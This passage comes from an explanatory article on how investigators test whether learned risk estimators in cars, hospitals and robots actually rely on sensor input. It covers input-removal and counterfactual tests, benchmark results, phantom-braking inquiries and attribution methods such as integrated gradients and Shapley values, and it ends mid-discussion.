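# Interpretability of learned risk estimators in safety-critical systems

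## What a learned risk estimator is and when its estimate lacks sensor support

A learned risk estimator is a trained model, or one output of a larger model, that scores how likely or how severe a harm is, such as a collision in the next few seconds or a patient's deterioration overnight. Engineers collect past cases, label each with what happened or how dangerous a person judged it to be, and train the model by adjusting it until its scores fit the labels. They don't write the scoring rule themselves, so the model can be accurate on average even when nobody, including its builders, can explain a particular score. Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that looks for such explanations. In safety-critical systems, where a score can make a car brake on a motorway before anyone has reviewed it, a basic question is whether the score rests on what the sensors measured.

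These estimators take several forms. In an automated car, the planner (the software that chooses the path) typically generates candidate paths, gives each a collision score, and picks one that scores low and still makes progress. In a hospital, a learned early-warning score uses a patient's vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the chance of deterioration within some number of hours, and staff get an alert when the estimate crosses a threshold. In aviation, engineers have trained small networks to score each avoiding manoeuvre using the relative position and speed of a nearby aircraft. Some driving systems have no separate risk number, so the estimate is an intermediate quantity somewhere inside the model, and an investigator has to find it before asking what it is based on.

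### Where an estimate comes from

Most of these models are neural networks, which compute in stages, or layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and passes every sum through a simple fixed function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. In symbols, layer *l* computes

a_l = f(W_l · a_(l−1) + b_l)

where W_l holds the weights, b_l holds constants that training also sets, and a_l is the list of results. Those results, for one particular input, are the layer's activations. The first layer receives the raw input, such as pixel brightnesses, and the last one outputs the score. Training fixes the weights, so they are the same at every junction, while the activations change with every camera frame. Whatever the model retains from its training data is therefore in the weights, and whatever it has extracted from the scene ahead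 has to appear in the activations. Activations carry no names, though. A layer may output thousands of them, and nothing marks one as "pedestrian".

A risk score has three sources. Sensor inputs are measurements of the present situation, such as camera images, lidar returns (distances measured by laser) or a heart rate. Context inputs are everything else the model receives, such as the planned route, the car's recent motion, a clinician's orders or a text prompt. The third source is the regularities that training has stored in the weights, for example that left turns were usually labeled dangerous. If an investigator blanks out the camera images, these regularities remain and the network still outputs a score.

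Sensor and context inputs mix early, and after that they are hard to separate by eye. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, built a small planner on top of a vision-language model, which is a network that takes images and text together. Their planner encodes the car's own state separately from the activations of the vision-language model, and then adds the two:

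h_fused = h_ego + α · h_VLM

Training sets α. If α were close to zero, the planner would rely mostly on the car's own state and barely use the images, but it would still produce confident-looking paths. The second term depends on a text prompt as well as video frames, because the vision-language model receives both, so it isn't purely sensor evidence either.

### The empty-road case

In an invented example, the empty-road case, a car is about to turn left and its camera shows an empty road. The driving model outputs a collision risk of 0.80. Annotators had labelled 80% of the left turns in its training data as dangerous.

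The reported number equals the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs in a class of situations before anyone considers the present evidence. Whether 0.80 is a reasonable report depends on how much an empty view ought to count, and Bayes' rule settles that once someone supplies one further figure. Suppose an empty view is one fifth as likely before a dangerous turn as before a safe one. In the odds form of the rule:

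- Prior odds of danger: 0.80 / 0.20 = 4
- Odds after seeing the empty road: 4 × 1/5 = 0.8
- Probability: 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.44

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 left turns in the data, 800 are dangerous and 200 are safe. If the view is empty before 10% of the dangerous turns and 50% of the safe ones, it is empty before 80 dangerous turns and 100 safe ones. So 80 of the 180 turns with an empty view, or 44%, are dangerous.

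A risk of 0.44 is still far too high for the car to turn. A model that used its camera perfectly would also have made the car wait, and a passenger could not have told the two models apart. The fault in this invented case is that the estimate did not change with the camera input, and could have been made knowing only that the car was turning left.

An estimate is unsupported when it does not change in the way the sensor evidence warrants. This applies to low scores as well as high ones. A score that stays at 0.05 while a cyclist rides into the path is unsupported, and is more dangerous than an unsupported high score. An estimate can also be unsupported even if it happens to be right. Lack of support is a matter of degree, since a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 would be a response to the empty road, but much too small a one.

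The 80% base rate is also suspect because it is the share of dangerous turns in the training data, and the share on real roads would be far lower. If it were 2%, the odds would start at about 0.02, and an empty view would lower the risk to roughly 0.4%. The invented model may therefore both take its base rate from unrepresentative data and fail to update from it, and fixing one fault would not fix the other.

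Anyone who has only the camera frame and the number 0.80 has six explanations to choose from.

| Explanation | What it would mean at the junction | Is 0.80 warranted? |
|---|---|---|
| Justified base rate | Such turns really are often dangerous, and the camera covers too little of the junction for an empty view to count | Yes |
| Visible precursor | Nothing is in the path, but something in view points to a hazard out of sight | Yes, if the sign is strong enough |
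| Dominant context input | The route instruction "turn left" sets the score and the image barely alters it | No |
| Shortcut | The score follows a pattern that went with danger labels in training but does not make a turn dangerous, such as a painted arrow | No |
| Unfamiliar input | The scene is unlike the training data, and the score is close to arbitrary | No |
| Sensor fault | A false signal, such as a stray radar echo, enters the model as evidence of an object | The score fits the evidence, but the evidence is false |

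### Hazards that are not yet visible

Investigators are more likely to dismiss the precursor explanation too quickly than any other. A scene can contain evidence of a hazard even when the hazard itself is not visible. Brake lights on the car ahead may be the first sign of an obstacle that only that car's driver can see, and a stopped bus may have a child behind it.

Liu and colleagues built a dataset around this interval, with 523 driving scenarios filmed from the driver's viewpoint. Experts marked when the precursor appeared, when the hazard became visible, and when the collision or near-collision happened. The median gap between precursor and visible hazard was 1.63 seconds, or about 23 metres at 50 km/h. The median time to the collision point was about 2.9 seconds from the precursor but only 1.5 from the visible hazard, so a system that waits to see the hazard loses roughly half the time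 it has to react. The largest group, 153 scenarios, consists of blind zones, where road layout or another driver's reaction suggests that someone is out of sight. In one highway scene, a black SUV's brake lights came on, and a high risk estimate would have been correct even with nothing in the lane. Before training on the dataset, the model found nothing unusual and advised keeping speed, but after training it inferred a possible obstacle and advised slowing down.

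To raise the estimate from 0.44 back to 0.80 in the empty-road case, a precursor must be five times as likely before a dangerous turn as before a safe one, among turns where the road looks empty. A bus blocking the only sightline might meet that threshold, but a distant parked car will not.

Models also report precursors that are absent from the scene. Liu and colleagues scored how well each model avoided unsupported risk claims, from 0 to 1 (higher is better). Seven vision-language models averaged between 0.017 and 0.128 before the special training and between 0.030 and 0.261 after it. Six of the seven improved, but even the best average was below one third, the score for a "weakly correct" answer. The test set was small (15% of the scenarios, or about 78), and another language model did the scoring. These systems also describe risks in words without giving a probability, so the results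 are only loosely applicable to numerical estimators.

When the researchers prompted one of the untrained models to name a precursor before the risk, instead of going straight to the risk, its score for avoiding unsupported claims fell from 0.184 to 0.043. The same change made no difference to another model. When they shortened the video from two seconds to one, both trained models they tested got better at naming the annotated hazard and worse at avoiding unsupported ones. A model can evidently become more accurate while its claims become less supported by the video, which is a reason not to treat accuracy as a measure of sensor support. In the low-scoring outputs the team read, the most common error, found in 80.6% of them, was attaching a position or an action to the wrong road user. Another common error was treating an irrelevant cue as part of a familiar risk pattern.

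### Telling the other explanations apart

A base rate justifies a high score only when the view is uninformative, and how informative a view is can change from minute to minute. The one-fifth ratio in the invented case assumes a camera with a decent view. In fog or low sun, the picture may look empty before a dangerous turn almost as often as before a safe one. The ratio then rises towards 1, and 0.80 becomes the right report if the base rate is 80%. A sound estimator therefore has to respond to the quality of its view as well as the content. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), concerns an alleged failure to do this in Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, which is in an estimated 2.4 million cars. The software allegedly failed to detect its own degraded state in reduced visibility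 and to warn the driver appropriately. A system that treats a blinded camera as a clear one will underestimate risk, the opposite of the error in the empty-road case, because it takes an empty picture as evidence of an empty road.

A high base rate can also inflate a model's test accuracy. In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) assembled 500 images of roads in Bangladesh and asked three vision-language models whether each contained a major hazard. The models were right 88.0% to 89.2% of the time, but 445 of the images did contain a hazard, so a program that always answered "hazard" would have scored 89.0%. The models' accuracy therefore isn't evidence that they used the images, though it doesn't prove they ignored them, because a model can reach the same total with a different mix of errors. The models did much worse on finer questions. The one with the best accuracy on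 severity, 61.2%, recognised none of the 58 high-severity scenes. The researchers had picked the images for variety and difficulty, and they warn against reading the 89% as the frequency of hazards on real roads. A model trained on a collection like this without correction could still learn that frequency.

Dominant context and shortcuts overlap. "Dominant" describes how much an input counts, and "shortcut" describes why training gave it that weight, so a route instruction can be both. The distinction still matters to the investigator because many shortcuts are in the sensor data. If the invented model scores left turns by a white arrow painted on the road, replacing the camera image with one that lacks the arrow lowers the score. This looks like healthy dependence on the sensors, but the model has taken nothing from the image that bears on danger. Clinical models can go wrong similarly,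 when a score follows a doctor's decision to order a test more closely than the patient's condition. Context can also supply an answer that merely sounds as if it came from the image. Al Maruf and colleagues cite DriveBench, which tested driving models on clean images, corrupted images, or text alone, and found that plausible answers may come from the text or from general knowledge.

A network outputs a number for any image of the right size, and that number may give no sign that the image was unfamiliar. Al Maruf and colleagues tested whether models would warn of a related problem when asked. They marked 285 of their images as likely to make a model wrongly infer Western road features, such as zebra crossings or formal lanes. The prompt warned the models against inventing such features and asked them to flag scenes where the risk arose, but they almost never did. This shows poor self-monitoring,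 but the test did not measure how often the models actually invented features.

An estimate that follows from a faulty sensor reading still counts as supported. If a radar echo from a metal sign looks like a stopped car, a model that raises its risk score has responded correctly to its input, and the fix belongs in the sensor or the software that cleans its signal. A driver who sees an empty road and feels the car brake can't tell whether the sensor or the model was at fault.

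### Phantom braking

Ordinary cars sometimes slow sharply with nothing ahead of them, which drivers call phantom braking. This looks much like the empty-road case.

The best-documented investigation concerns Tesla. NHTSA opened it on 16 February 2022, when owner complaints had grown from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314. It covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) gives a final count of 1,182 owner complaints and 25,731 manufacturer reports. In a typical complaint, the car was at highway speed under cruise control or Autopilot and lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane, and many described sunny weather with shadows on the road. They usually overrode the slowdown with the accelerator. NHTSA identified no collisions.

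NHTSA closed the file on 29 June 2026 without action by the manufacturer, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but added that closing it is not a finding that no safety defect exists. Reported incidents had fallen from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Two software updates that Tesla released in February and March 2022 to address unexpected deceleration may account for part of the decline. Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often unexpected deceleration occurs, since NHTSA found that they rose around recalls and press coverage.

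Honda's cases involve automatic emergency braking, a separate function that is meant to act only when a collision threatens, and they include crashes. In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into CR-V and Accord models to an engineering analysis, the step it must take before it can demand a recall. The inquiry covered around 3 million vehicles (Carrier Management, 2024). NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints from owners, and across all its sources it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to the alleged defect. Honda suggested that some customers did not adequately understand the system. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. On 24 July 2026 Honda announced a software update for 2018–20 Accords and 2017–19 CR-Vs, a narrower range of model years than the investigation covers. Owner notification was due to start in late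 August, according to *Product Update*, a notice to dealers of the same date (Blank, 2026).

Other makes and models have drawn similar complaints. Another engineering analysis covers the 2019–2022 Honda Insight and Passport, for which NHTSA listed 475 reports and three crashes. An investigation of Freightliner trucks opened in May 2023 after 18 complaints, and the trucking trade outlet Land Line describes it as still active. In some of those incidents, the truck stopped completely in its lane. Truckers commenting on a proposed braking rule blamed overpass shadows and guardrails on curves.

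Very little is public about what happened inside any of these systems. For Honda, the only information is that American Honda's *Product Update* (2026) attributes the deceleration to "software programming issues", which could mean a badly set threshold in hand-written code or a fault in a trained network. For Tesla, the two hints are the shadows and NHTSA's observation that some of the behaviour in the company's data aligned with its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Both fit a model that mistakes a dark patch on the road for an object and has no radar data to correct the error. They fit a shortcut learned from training images about as well, and NHTSA names no root cause. It asked Tesla for its own assessment of the problem in letters of May 2022 and July 2024, but the closing summary includes no technical explanation.

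The Honda dealers who could not reproduce the braking had run into a practical limit on every kind of inspection. To rerun the network and recompute each activation, an investigator needs the sensor data from the moment of braking and a copy of the software as it was that day. The driver's description of an empty road cannot replace them.

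## Testing whether the estimate depends on the sensors

An investigator can learn a good deal about an estimate without looking inside the network. They can change one input, hold everything else fixed, and run the model again to see whether the score changes. In the full procedure, the investigator replays the recorded input to confirm that the estimate repeats, removes or swaps one input at a time, edits a single object in the scene, and then varies several inputs together. This works on any model the investigator can run, even if the manufacturer keeps its weights secret.

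### Replaying the recorded moment

A replay needs every context input as well as the sensor data and the matching software. The planner in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), for instance, takes a front-camera image, four seconds of the car's own motion sampled four times a second, and a route instruction (straight, left or right). An investigator who has the image but not the motion history can't reproduce that planner's output. If the replayed score differs from the one on the road, the log or the software version is probably wrong, and in any further test the investigator would be analysing a score the car didn't produce.

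The investigator then runs the same input several times, because some models sample their answers at random and some vary slightly between runs on a remote server even at settings that should prevent it. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models choose actions for a simulated car and a simulated drone, and sent each image twice. One model gave a different answer the second time for 79% of the images. It changed its answer 77% of the time when the researchers replaced the images with plain grey, so that result is not evidence that the model relied on the camera. A conventional significance test nevertheless gave p below 0.0001 for the dependence. For a numerical estimator, the spread of scores across identical runs is the noise floor, and smaller effects cannot be distinguished from noise. If the model in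 the empty-road case returns exactly 0.80 on every replay, even a change of 0.02 is real.

### Removing or swapping one input

An investigator can remove an input by replacing it with something neutral, such as a grey frame, or swap it for a recording from another moment. Both methods require only the ability to feed files to the model, and both can show whether the score depends on that input at all.

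De Curtò and colleagues tested models by replacing the input image. A grey frame tests whether the model uses the image, and a real frame from another scenario tests whether it uses this particular scene. A mirrored frame tests whether it has the geometry right, because a model that chose "left" should now choose "right". Six of their models failed the mirror test badly, and the best of them swapped left and right correctly in 13.4% of cases. Two of the six were still good at judging whether the vehicle ahead was close. The researchers also wrote a simple program that measured the gap from the images alone, with an average error of 9 centimetres, so the failures can't be blamed on uninformative images.

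Some driving systems look up written risk rules and pass them to the model with the camera frames. A rule can match the objects in a scene even though its conditions don't hold there. In *Beyond Retrieval Relevance*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied only the risk information supplied to such a system. Rules they had first checked against the scene gave a collision-avoidance score 2.76 points higher than rules chosen for relevance. If such a system reports a high risk on an empty road, swapping the retrieved text is as sensible a test as swapping the image.

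### Editing one object

To find out which part of an image mattered, the investigator adds or deletes one object, leaves the rest unchanged, and sees whether the risk estimate changes. Blanking the whole image can't show this. The edited image is called a counterfactual input. Making one requires a simulator or an image-editing tool, and someone has to check the result.

Some of the clearest cases come from robotics. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the robot arm still went through the motion of grasping it where it usually stood. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), researchers tested six robot-control models after swapping the positions of the requested object and another one. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, and the sixth reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. The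 models had evidently memorised a position, but either the look of the scene or the wording of the instruction could have triggered its retrieval. To find out which, the researchers kept the scene fixed and requested a different object. Three of the models still went to the original task's location, so they were retrieving the position from the scene.

Driving models that write out their reasoning need a further check, because a change in the scene can affect the text and the planned path differently. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tested this by removing objects from driving scenes and comparing both outputs. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the missing object and the paths changed, but some paths didn't match the manoeuvre the new reasoning described. An investigator should therefore measure the risk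 score itself rather than rely on the model's account of it.

### The two-by-two table

In the invented empty-road case, the investigator runs the model four times, with the real or a blank image and with either route instruction.

| | Left turn | Straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Real image (empty road) | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Blank image | 0.78 | 0.10 |

Changing the image moves the estimate by 0.02 under either instruction, and changing the instruction moves it by 0.68 with either image, so the two inputs do not interact.

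The missing interaction between the camera image and the route is suspicious, because what a driver needs to see depends on the route. A driver turning left has to check oncoming traffic and the road being entered, while a driver going straight mostly needs to see the lane ahead. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into a planner by projecting each candidate path into the camera views and scoring it using the part of the picture along the path. This change improved planning scores on three different planners. A model that used its camera this way would respond more strongly to the same picture on some routes than on others.

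The image also moves the score in the wrong direction. An image of an empty road should lower the score from the 0.80 base rate to 0.44, but the invented model's score rises by 0.02 when it receives the real image.

An interaction can appear on one scale and not on another. In log-odds, the image adds 0.12 to the left-turn score and 0.20 to the straight-on score, so there is a slight interaction. Log-odds are arguably the better scale, because under Bayes' rule the log-odds contributions of independent pieces of evidence add. The choice makes no practical difference here, because the route adds about 3.4, far more than the image does.

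### From one junction to many scenes

Four runs describe one junction. To describe the model, the investigator collects many images and several route instructions, runs every combination, and splits each score into parts:

r_ij = m + a_i + b_j + c_ij

Here r_ij is the risk score for image *i* with route *j*, and m is the average of all the scores. a_i is the amount by which image *i* shifts the score on average, b_j is the same for route *j*, and the interaction c_ij is whatever remains. Analysis of variance squares each kind of term and adds the squares over all the runs. When every combination occurs equally often, the sums for image, route and interaction add up exactly to the total variation, so each can be stated as a share of that total.

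For the invented table, m is 0.45, the image terms are ±0.01, the route terms are ±0.34 and the interaction terms are zero:

- Image: 4 × 0.01² = 0.0004
- Route: 4 × 0.34² = 0.4624
- Image share: 0.0004 / 0.4628, or about 0.1%

Running each combination repeatedly adds a noise term, and further inputs, such as the motion history, add their own terms. The effects are squared so that increases and decreases in the score don't cancel out. If half the images raise the score by 0.2 and half lower it by 0.2, their average effect is zero, but the image share is still positive.

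These shares depend on the chosen inputs as well as the model. If every image shows an empty road, even a perfect estimator will have a small image share. A share can also be large when there is little total variation. De Curtò and colleagues calculated the share of variation in each model's actions that the scene layout explained. The highest was 28.3%, for a model that chose the same action 98.2% of the time and so had hardly any variation to explain. Reporting the variation in the score's own units alongside the share would make such cases clear.

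Some combinations of inputs never occur on a road, such as a hard-braking history with a picture of an open motorway. If the investigator leaves these combinations out, the inputs become correlated and their shares overlap. One way to divide the overlap is to use Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order of adding the inputs.

### Planners that barely needed their cameras

The best-known removal test in driving dates from 2023. At the time, researchers compared planners on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, mostly by open-loop evaluation. This method scores a planner's proposed path by its distance from the path the human driver took, and nothing in the recording reacts to the planner.

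Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested VAD, a leading planner of the time that used camera images and ego status (the car's own speed, acceleration and turning). When they blanked every camera, VAD's object-detection score fell from 45.5 to zero, but its average distance from the human driver's path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the cameras alone and halved the reported speed, that distance rose to 3.19 metres. They also trained a small network on only ego status and the driving command. Its average error was 0.35 metres, slightly lower than VAD's.

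Much of this is due to the data. In nuScenes, 73.9% of the driving is straight, and continuing at the current speed is usually close to what the human did, so ego status is an easy shortcut for a model to learn.

VAD did make some use of its cameras. With blank images, its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the rate at which its planned paths crossed the kerb rose from 2.47% to 3.71%. These rates are low, but each rose by half or more, while the distance error grew by nine centimetres. Later work has confirmed that distance is an insensitive measure. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) suppressed a planner's responses to objects that could not physically affect the car, and the open-loop measures changed by less than 0.1 metres. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), leaving altered camera views out of training barely changed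 the open-loop error but made driving much worse in closed-loop tests, where a simulator responds to each action.

Designers have mostly kept ego status as an input. *S2Planner* (2026) describes a planner that combines three front cameras with speed, acceleration, past positions and a driving command, and declines to call it an image-only method. Whether ego status lowers performance seems to depend on the training. According to *DriveMLP* (2026), adding it to a transformer trained to imitate human drivers lowered the planning score from 61.25 to 54.76. Adding it to a smaller network trained by trial and error in a simulator raised the score from 78.79 to 90.38. A plausible reason is that a planner that merely continues its present motion eventually hits something in the simulator, and training penalises it.

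*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that planners built on language models also scored much lower without the ego and navigation inputs, while removing their written reasoning made little difference.

### Answering questions about missing images

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents DriveBench, which tests twelve vision-language models on driving questions with clean images, fifteen kinds of corrupted image, and fully black images. GPT-4o answered 59.0% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. The larger Qwen2-VL model fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on the same questions, so at least one model relied on the image. People did markedly worse with corrupted images, which confirms that the corruption removed useful information.

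The models could answer without seeing the images partly because the questions contained clues. Many named the camera and the object's position in the frame, which give a fair indication of how the object is moving. In the dataset the team started from, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own next movement were "going straight". The team rebalanced the questions, but one model still answered "going ahead" under every kind of corruption.

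Some of the flat results in DriveBench are uninformative. On four-option questions about the car's behaviour, where guessing would give 25%, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with images and 24.0% without, so removing the images could hardly lower its score. The models tested are also several generations old.

In later tests, de Curtò and colleagues let the models drive in a road simulator. A policy that always chose "slow" crashed in 3.1% of runs, compared with 37.5% for a scripted controller that knew the true position of every vehicle. One vision-language model crashed only once in 12 runs, but it had chosen "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions. The study also found that two models did use the images to judge whether there was a hazard close ahead. Their combined votes on original and mirrored images were 95.6% accurate on 272 new frames. Image use therefore has to be tested separately for each kind of judgement.

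In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six visual benchmarks without supplying the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy, and medical benchmarks were the easiest to answer without images. The team then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. It outscored all the leading multimodal models on held-out questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

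Those results are stronger evidence against the benchmarks than against the models. A model that answers correctly with and without an image may still have used the image when it had one, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the comparison only as a proxy for image use. Researchers can also keep the image and remove clues from the question. *SurgCheck* (2026) replaced the names of surgical instruments with the word "tool" and removed similar hints. Accuracy dropped substantially, although the images and the correct answers were unchanged.

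A model's own warnings are a poor substitute for these tests. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model given 60 medical exam questions with blank images mentioned the blank image in 35, but declined to answer in only four to six. Its answers were also no easier to change by argument when the image was blank than when it was real.

### Why a blank image can mislead

A blank frame is an unfamiliar input, so the model's response to it may be poor evidence of how the model uses ordinary frames. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three models that normally used the image then answered every question about whether a finding was present with "no", if they answered at all. An image-only classifier answered "yes" for 84% of the cat photographs.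 In the empty-road case, the 0.78 might likewise be the model's output for any unfamiliar image, and its closeness to 0.80 might be a coincidence.

Refusals can also look like image use. One model that de Curtò and colleagues tested seemed to respond strongly to grey frames, but the whole effect came from unreadable replies. There were 54 out of 144 with grey frames and one with real frames. The model's readable decisions did not change. The wording of the prompt matters too. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 generally did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when asked the question as usual. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) therefore tested models without telling them that the images had been left out.

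The best remedy is to swap in real images from matched cases. Lotfinia and colleagues kept each question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's, once where the correct answer stayed the same and once where it became the opposite. A model that uses the X-ray should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second.

| Model | Correct answers changed by a same-answer X-ray | Correct answers changed by an opposite-answer X-ray |
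|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed when it was given new pictures, but about as much when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. A single swap would not have revealed this. Even Gemma kept almost half of its originally correct answers after the evidence for them was reversed.

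At the invented junction, the investigator would keep the left-turn instruction and the motion history, but replace the image with a frame of another empty junction, then with a frame of a junction with traffic. In the counts behind the 0.44 figure, something was in view before 720 of the dangerous turns and 100 of the safe ones, so a sound estimator would report about 0.88 for the frame with traffic. If the invented model stays near 0.80 for both frames, the blank image was not the cause. The two junctions should have the same layout, light and road markings, because otherwise a model that relies on a painted arrow could pass the test.

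### Artefacts, substitutes and averages

Object edits have a similar weakness. Erasing a car may leave a smear or the car's shadow, and the model may react to that. The control is an equally large edit somewhere irrelevant. When Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked, Qwen3-VL changed 17.5% of its correct answers. When they blacked out an equal area in a comparable part of the chest, it changed 13.5%, so most of the apparent effect came from the black rectangle. With a rectangle in the corner of the image, it changed only 9.8%, so using that as the control would have made the marked region seem more important.

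Guo and colleagues avoid damaged pixels by deleting an object's entry from the planner's internal list of perceived objects. This tests only how the planner uses the list, so it doesn't detect faults in how the planner builds the list from images.

Removing inputs one at a time fails to reveal a dependence when the model can use either of two inputs. If the camera and the lidar both register a pedestrian and the model needs only one of them, removing either leaves the score unchanged, so both look unused. Removing both together exposes the dependence. The same information can also enter a model by two routes. Li and colleagues found that some planners received ego status in their image-processing stage as well as in the planning stage. One of these, UniAD, had an average error of 1.03 metres with no ego status, 0.66 with it in the image stage only, and 0.46 with it in both. Removing it from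 the planning stage alone would therefore not have produced a camera-only planner. Motion history raises a related problem, because a recording of a human driver slowing down partly reveals what that driver saw.

An average can hide results in the scenes that matter most. When Li and colleagues added map perception to a simple planner, its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns made up only 13% of the test scenes, so this improvement didn't show in the overall collision rate, which rose from 0.59% to 0.89%. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images barely changed the scores on three of 13 tasks but lowered them by up to 60 percentage points on others.

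A reassuring average can also conceal problems in individual frames. In the planner that Guo and colleagues audited, vehicles and people that could physically affect the car had, on average, 9.5 times as much influence on the path as those that could not. In some frames, though, one that could not affect the car moved the path as far as one that could.

Investigators can guard against this by reporting results for each type of scene, listing the largest single-scene effects beside the mean, and deliberately collecting rare scenes. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find them. If the camera matters in one scene in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 random scenes to have a 95% chance of including one of them. The 0.02 image effect in the empty-road case applies to only one junction, and the same model might respond sharply to a pedestrian on a crossing.

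## Attribution: dividing the estimate among the inputs

An attribution method divides a risk score among all the inputs at once, giving each pixel, sensor reading or context input a positive or negative share. Testing a camera image one pixel at a time would take thousands of runs and would miss pixels that matter only in combination. For images, software usually displays the shares as a heat map, or saliency map, in which the pixels with the largest shares have the brightest colours.

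Engineers already use saliency maps in safety work. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) assess a network that sorts X-ray images of steel welds by defect, and write that saliency maps "build trust and support risk mitigation". The costs they calculate for using the network depend on its error counts, such as the 7 of 45 porous welds it classed as sound, and a saliency map does not change those counts. A map can also show bright patches when the score hardly depends on the image, which is the main danger for anyone investigating an unsupported estimate.

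### Four ways to divide a score

The simplest method uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel, so it is a quick first check. The gradient describes tiny changes correctly but misses an input's contribution where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Risk scores close to 1 have the same problem, because the function that keeps them below 1 flattens out there.

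Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients at many points between a reference input, called the baseline, and the actual input. The share of input *i* is

a_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dt

Here F is the score, x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. Usually 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral to within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The method needs access to the network's gradients and works best on inputs that can vary smoothly, such as pixels. It has exposed faults such as a shortcut that Sundararajan and colleagues found in a model for sorting questions, which treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

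Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. To apply them to a model, the investigator starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and notes how much each one changes the score. The Shapley value is the average change over every possible order:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The other inputs take baseline values, or the software averages over values from the data. The calculation doesn't require access to the model's weights, but an exact answer takes 2ⁿ runs of the model, which is over a million for twenty inputs. SHAP, the most popular tool, therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets, and for images it blanks out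 groups of pixels. Shapley values are most practical for models with few inputs, such as a table of vital signs.

Layer-wise relevance propagation makes one backward pass from the score, splitting each unit's share among the units in the layer below according to what each contributed. It is mainly used to make heat maps. Its results depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote the same function as two networks and compared the shares for inputs of 3 and 1. Relevance propagation gave 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other, while integrated gradients gave 1.5 and −0.5 in both. An investigator could therefore get different heat maps from the developer's copy of a model and the optimised copy in the car, even if the two always output the same risk.

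Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole score to the first input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties, but later researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives corrected lists of properties that do single it out, but a user who doesn't need those properties has no mathematical reason to prefer it.

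### How much there is to divide

Integrated gradients and Shapley values do share one property, completeness. The shares add up to the score for the actual input minus the score for the baseline:

Σ a_i = F(x) − F(x′)

Rearranged, this is F(x) = F(x′) + Σ a_i. The method divides only the second term, and the baseline's own score remains undivided.

In the invented empty-road case, suppose the baseline is a blank image and the route stays at "left". The model outputs 0.78 for the blank image and 0.80 for the real one, so the shares of all the pixels add up to 0.02. The remaining 0.78, or 97.5% of the estimate, does not appear on the map. A viewer can't see this, because plotting software commonly divides every share by the largest one before choosing colours. In the table below, the 0.02 is divided among three patches of the image. In a second invented model, the image accounts for 0.60, divided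 in the same proportions.

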